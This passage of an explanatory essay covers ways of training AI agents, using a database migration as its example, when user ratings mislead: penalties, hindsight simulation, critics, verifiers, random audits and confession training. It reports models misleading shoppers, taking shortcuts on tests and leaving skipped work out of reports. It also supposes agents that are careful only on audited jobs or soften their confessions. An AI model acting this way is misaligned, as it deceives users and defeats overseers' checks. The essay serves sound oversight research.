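Customers might also choose agents by their goals. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, let human sellers delegate their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and choose its goal. When customers could see the goal, models whose goal included the customer's payoff won most of the business, and the market did very well even without liability. These gains disappeared when the goal was hidden. Customers could rely on the goal they were shown because the researchers guaranteed it, but an owner who reads that an agent "puts customers first" can't check that claim any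 more easily than they can check the backup.

### Penalties and records for AI agents

Liability was the most dependable remedy in all three studies, but developers can't copy it at full strength, because the laboratory software prevented liable sellers from undertreating. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a training penalty for faults discovered later, which is a weaker deterrent when fewer faults are discovered. If cheating saves the agent 4 points and is detected with probability d, the penalty must exceed 4/d. That means more than 40 points if one case in ten is detected, and more than 200 if one in fifty is. A penalty also deters only the faults it covers. Liable sellers could still charge for treatment they hadn't given, and an agent penalized for lost records could still recommend a needlessly large system.

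Verifiability here means having a complete record of what the agent did. But the owner could receive every command from the migration and still not know that the commands should include a restore test. A record becomes useful when someone who understands it reads it and their assessment affects training. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the Qwen Team screened out badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's actions to stop its coding models from taking shortcuts on tests. The share of test tasks that the model passed with a suspicious shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team introduced both measures together, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from monitoring.

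### Rating the work after its consequences

Another remedy is to let people see how things turned out before they rate the work. Liang and colleagues developed a version for the imitation shop in which training on immediate ratings had taught an assistant to mislead customers. They call it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS, and it goes as follows:

1. A real or simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy.
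2. A language model simulates what happens next, for example whether the new television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. An evaluator, who may be a person or another model, sees this outcome and then judges the conversation.
4. Training uses these judgements in the same way as it would use ordinary ratings.

The simulation has to leave out what the assistant said. Otherwise, an assistant that oversold the television might also get a better simulated outcome. An independent simulation may still be wrong, but the assistant can't exploit its errors the way it can exploit errors in user ratings.

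In the comparison, the model trained with this method served real shoppers better. In the simulated shop, the true score after training was 0.18 with hindsight and −0.71 with immediate ratings, on a scale where 1 means always buying the cheapest suitable product. The accuracy of the simulation mattered less than one might expect. The score was still 0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself instead of a model ten times its size. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

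All of these outcomes were easy to simulate because the shop's product table lists whether a television has 8K resolution. To simulate the small firm's next six months, a language model would need the information that 100 records were missing, and a developer who knew that wouldn't need the simulation. Liang and colleagues accept that work with many stages will need more elaborate methods. For a migration, it would be better to test the result on a real machine. The developer could restore the backup to a spare server, look up a few hundred random customers and prepare a trial newsletter, then show the owner the results before asking for a rating.

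Where no test can do this, the developer has to wait. Liang and colleagues calculate how much waiting helps if users care about each period γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. After a wait of N periods, the largest possible error in comparing two pieces of work is proportional to γ^(N+1). If users care 1% less about each day than the one before, waiting 30 days removes 26% of this worst-case error, and waiting a year removes 97%.

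By then the developer has probably replaced the agent, but can still use its late results to train a model that predicts how new agents' work will turn out. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, called a critic, trained on real programming work on OpenHands. The late result was the share of the agent's code that survived in the version the programmers finally adopted. The researchers could calculate this for only 4% of about 152,000 pieces of work. But for all of them, a language model could mark 24 warning signs and user reactions in the record, such as too little testing or a request to undo changes. The critic learned to predict these as well as code survival.

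On new work, the critic ranked successful code above unsuccessful code 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks did so 45% of the time. In another test, critics chose among eight attempts at the same bug fix, on tasks where some attempts succeeded and some failed. The best critic chose a correct fix 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

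Training on the warning signs also made the critic more reliable across agents. In choosing among four attempts, a critic trained on survival alone did 7.0 percentage points better than chance with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 8.1 points worse than chance with Claude Opus 4.5. A critic also trained on the warning signs did better than chance with both models, by 3.9 and 2.6 points respectively.

Better selection improved training only slightly. A model fine-tuned on work the critic had chosen solved 47.8% of 500 test tasks, up from 46.6%. The difference is six tasks, which could be luck. A model fine-tuned on the same amount of work whose code had survived solved 50.4%.

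A critic of this kind could notice that the record contains no restore test, which the database's owner can't. But the untested backup also stays in place, because nobody has a reason to replace it. The critic would only learn that the missing test matters if its training data included owners who had needed their backups.

### Checking the result

A developer can also have a program or another model inspect the work. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, a scorer that judged the task and saw the agent's actions recognised success far better than one that imitated a satisfied shopper. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate checker for agents that operate websites.

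One way to get a better signal is to give each attempt two scores. The process score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task. The outcome score is yes if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and no otherwise. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page and has no password can get a full process score and still fail on outcome. A single score would either penalize the agent's good work or reward the attempt as if the user got what they wanted.

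The checker writes its criteria before it sees the attempt, because a model that has seen the agent's work tends to write criteria that fit that work. For each criterion, it then selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole attempt and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. A further pass checks for side effects nobody requested, such as an extra item in the shopping basket.

On 106 attempts labelled by people, the checker accepted 8% of the failures, while WebVoyager, an older checker, accepted 60%. Part of the improvement came from a better underlying model, since WebVoyager accepted only 28% of the failures when it used the same model as the new checker. The new checker also rejected 31% of the successes, compared with 12% for the original WebVoyager. If 30% of an agent's attempts succeed, these rates imply that 79% of the attempts the new checker accepts are real successes,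 compared with 39% for the original WebVoyager. Losing some good examples is usually acceptable when a developer is selecting training data, unless the checker keeps rejecting the same unusual but valid approach.

In the migration, the criteria would be the weak point. Rosset and colleagues removed requirements that the user never stated, because language models tend to invent requirements and then unfairly mark agents down for missing them. But an owner who doesn't know about restore tests won't ask for one, so a checker that sticks to the request may not look for one either. Experts could solve this for common jobs by writing a standard list of requirements for each.

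Long programming tasks are harder to check because each program can go wrong in its own way. The Qwen Team built an evaluator agent for these tasks. It turns the written description into a checklist, examines the finished program, runs its own tests and gives an overall score. The team tested the agent on 104 tasks with up to four attempts at each, measuring how often it picked the attempt that did best on the original software's tests.

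| Change to the evaluator's instructions | Picked the best attempt |
|---|---|
| Run the code instead of only reading it | 57.9% |
| Also test the program as a whole | 63.9% |
| Don't repair the code, rely on its own tests or excuse its failures | 62.4% |
| Read only the parts of the code that matter | 67.4% |
| Follow a longer list of detailed rules | 59.6% |

Human reviewers have some of these faults too. Before the third change, the evaluator sometimes fixed a bug and then gave the program credit for working. The last row shows that adding rules can make an evaluator worse, at least when the model can't keep track of them all.

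The evaluator picked the best attempt more often, 67.4% of the time, but its wrong choices were further from the best attempt than before. The average gap between its choice and the best attempt therefore stayed about the same, at 0.089 compared with 0.086 before, on a scale from 0 to 1. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best attempt 70.4% of the time and reduced the gap to 0.052.

The team then trained a model on 9,139 attempts that the evaluator had scored highly. Its benchmark score rose from 11.41 to 23.52, compared with 21.61 for a random selection of the same size. Training on all 19,050 attempts, good and bad, gave 24.75. Filtering therefore helped for a fixed amount of data, but less than roughly doubling the data did. The same model had produced and evaluated the attempts, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

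### Auditing a random sample

Some faults take an expert to find. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 migrations a month, and a database administrator takes four hours to audit one, at $150 an hour. Auditing every migration would cost $6 million a month, while auditing a random 2%, or 200 migrations, would cost $120,000. Spread over all 10,000 migrations, that is $12 each.

If 30% of the migrations have a serious hidden fault, the developer can estimate that figure to within about six percentage points from 200 audits. Those audits also have an 87% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects only 1% of jobs. They are much less useful for detecting small improvements. To reliably detect a drop in the fault rate from 30% to 25% in a new version of the agent, the developer would need about 1,250 audits of each version, which would take more than a year at this pace and cost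 $1.5 million.

Audits can also correct the reward. Let S be the owner's rating, Q the auditor's, and a the share of jobs audited. If the developer uses S as the reward for jobs without an audit and

S + (Q − S)/a

for jobs with one, the average reward equals Q, however biased the owners are. For example, suppose that owners give five stars to migrations that an auditor would give two. With a at 0.02, 49 migrations in every 50 earn 5 and the audited one earns 5 − 150 = −145, which averages out at 2.

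The method is unbiased but extremely noisy. In this example the rewards have a standard deviation of 21 stars, although the underlying scale has only five. Developers often cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, but doing so here would bring back much of the bias. It would probably be better to use the audits to train a critic, as Wang and colleagues did with their 4% of labelled work, and let the critic score the remaining jobs.

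This depends on the developer choosing which jobs to audit at random, after delivery. If the agent can tell which jobs will be audited, it can learn to be careful only on those. Auditing only the jobs that owners complain about would miss satisfied owners whose records are missing. An auditor also needs access to the firm's customer data, which many firms will refuse, possibly including those with the most complicated migrations.

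Experts make mistakes too. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, two people judging the same attempt agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.53 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they saw the automated checker's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly all from success to failure. Some may have been deferring to the checker, but it had generally pointed to a failure they had missed.

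Random mistakes by auditors do limited harm. If auditors miss a quarter of all faults regardless of what the agent did, every version of the agent looks better than it is, but the ranking stays the same. Missing faults mainly when the report is well written is more dangerous, because the audit then has the same bias as the owner's rating. Auditors can easily guard against this by inspecting the database before reading the agent's report.

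### Training agents to admit what they skipped

The agent often has information that no one else has. It has a record of its own commands, so it could report that it never tried to restore the backup. Greenblatt found that models that leave such things out of their reports usually admit them when asked directly whether they followed all the instructions.

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) builds on a similar idea. After the model answers, it is asked for a separate report, a "confession", on how well it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and its content doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen in training. When the model had lied or hidden a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made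 its confessions modestly more honest.

The developer must keep the two rewards separate. If each confessed fault reduced the main reward, the agent would score higher by confessing less. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for an admitted fault and the developer audits 2% of jobs. For confession to give the higher average score, the penalty for a hidden fault found in an audit must exceed 50 points. With separate rewards, the agent loses nothing by admitting a fault, so even a small chance of detection gives it a reason to be honest.

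The developer still needs some evidence of what happened to judge whether a confession is honest. The command log is enough to check whether the agent skipped a restore test. The case of the 100 missing records is harder, because an agent that never compared the totals may sincerely believe that all the records arrived. The agent can still confess that it didn't compare the totals, which would tell the developer where to look.

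Confessions are also more useful to the developer than to the owner, who may not understand why an untested backup matters. If owners give fewer stars whenever the agent confesses something, the developer will be tempted to leave confessions out of the report, or the agent will learn to word them so that nobody worries.

### Who should answer which question

The user's opinion is still needed with any of these remedies. An auditor can count records but doesn't know whether the shop's staff like the new search page. The developer can therefore replace the single star rating with several narrower questions and ask each one of whoever can answer it.

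| Question about the migration | Where to get the answer | When |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the system the owner wants? | The owner, from the plan | Before the work starts |
| Does it suit the way the staff work? | The owner and staff | After a few weeks of use |
| Is the report clear? | The owner | On delivery |
| Did all 5,000 records arrive? | An automatic comparison | On delivery |
| Can the backup be restored? | A trial on a spare server | On delivery |
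| Is the report true? | A checker with the command record | On delivery |
| Did the firm need so large a system? | An expert, for a random sample | Within a few months |

Asking people whether a report was clear can mislead, because they can find it clear and still misunderstand it. To check the owner's understanding, the developer could ask how many records were moved and whether anyone has tested the backup, then compare the answers with the facts.

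The developer also has to combine the check results with the user's rating. Adding them lets an agent offset a failed check with a more pleasing report. Suppose a successful restore test is worth 1 point and each star is worth 1. A three-star job with a working backup then scores 4, the same as a four-star job without one. If the developer counts the stars only when the essential checks pass, the scores are 3 and 0. But an agent that almost never passes then gets zero nearly every time and has little to learn from, so it may need partial credit for each check early in training.

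Finally, the developer can ask users which parts of the work they have tried. If an owner has looked up fifty customers but never opened the backup, a five-star rating is evidence only about the lookups, and training should treat the backup as unrated.
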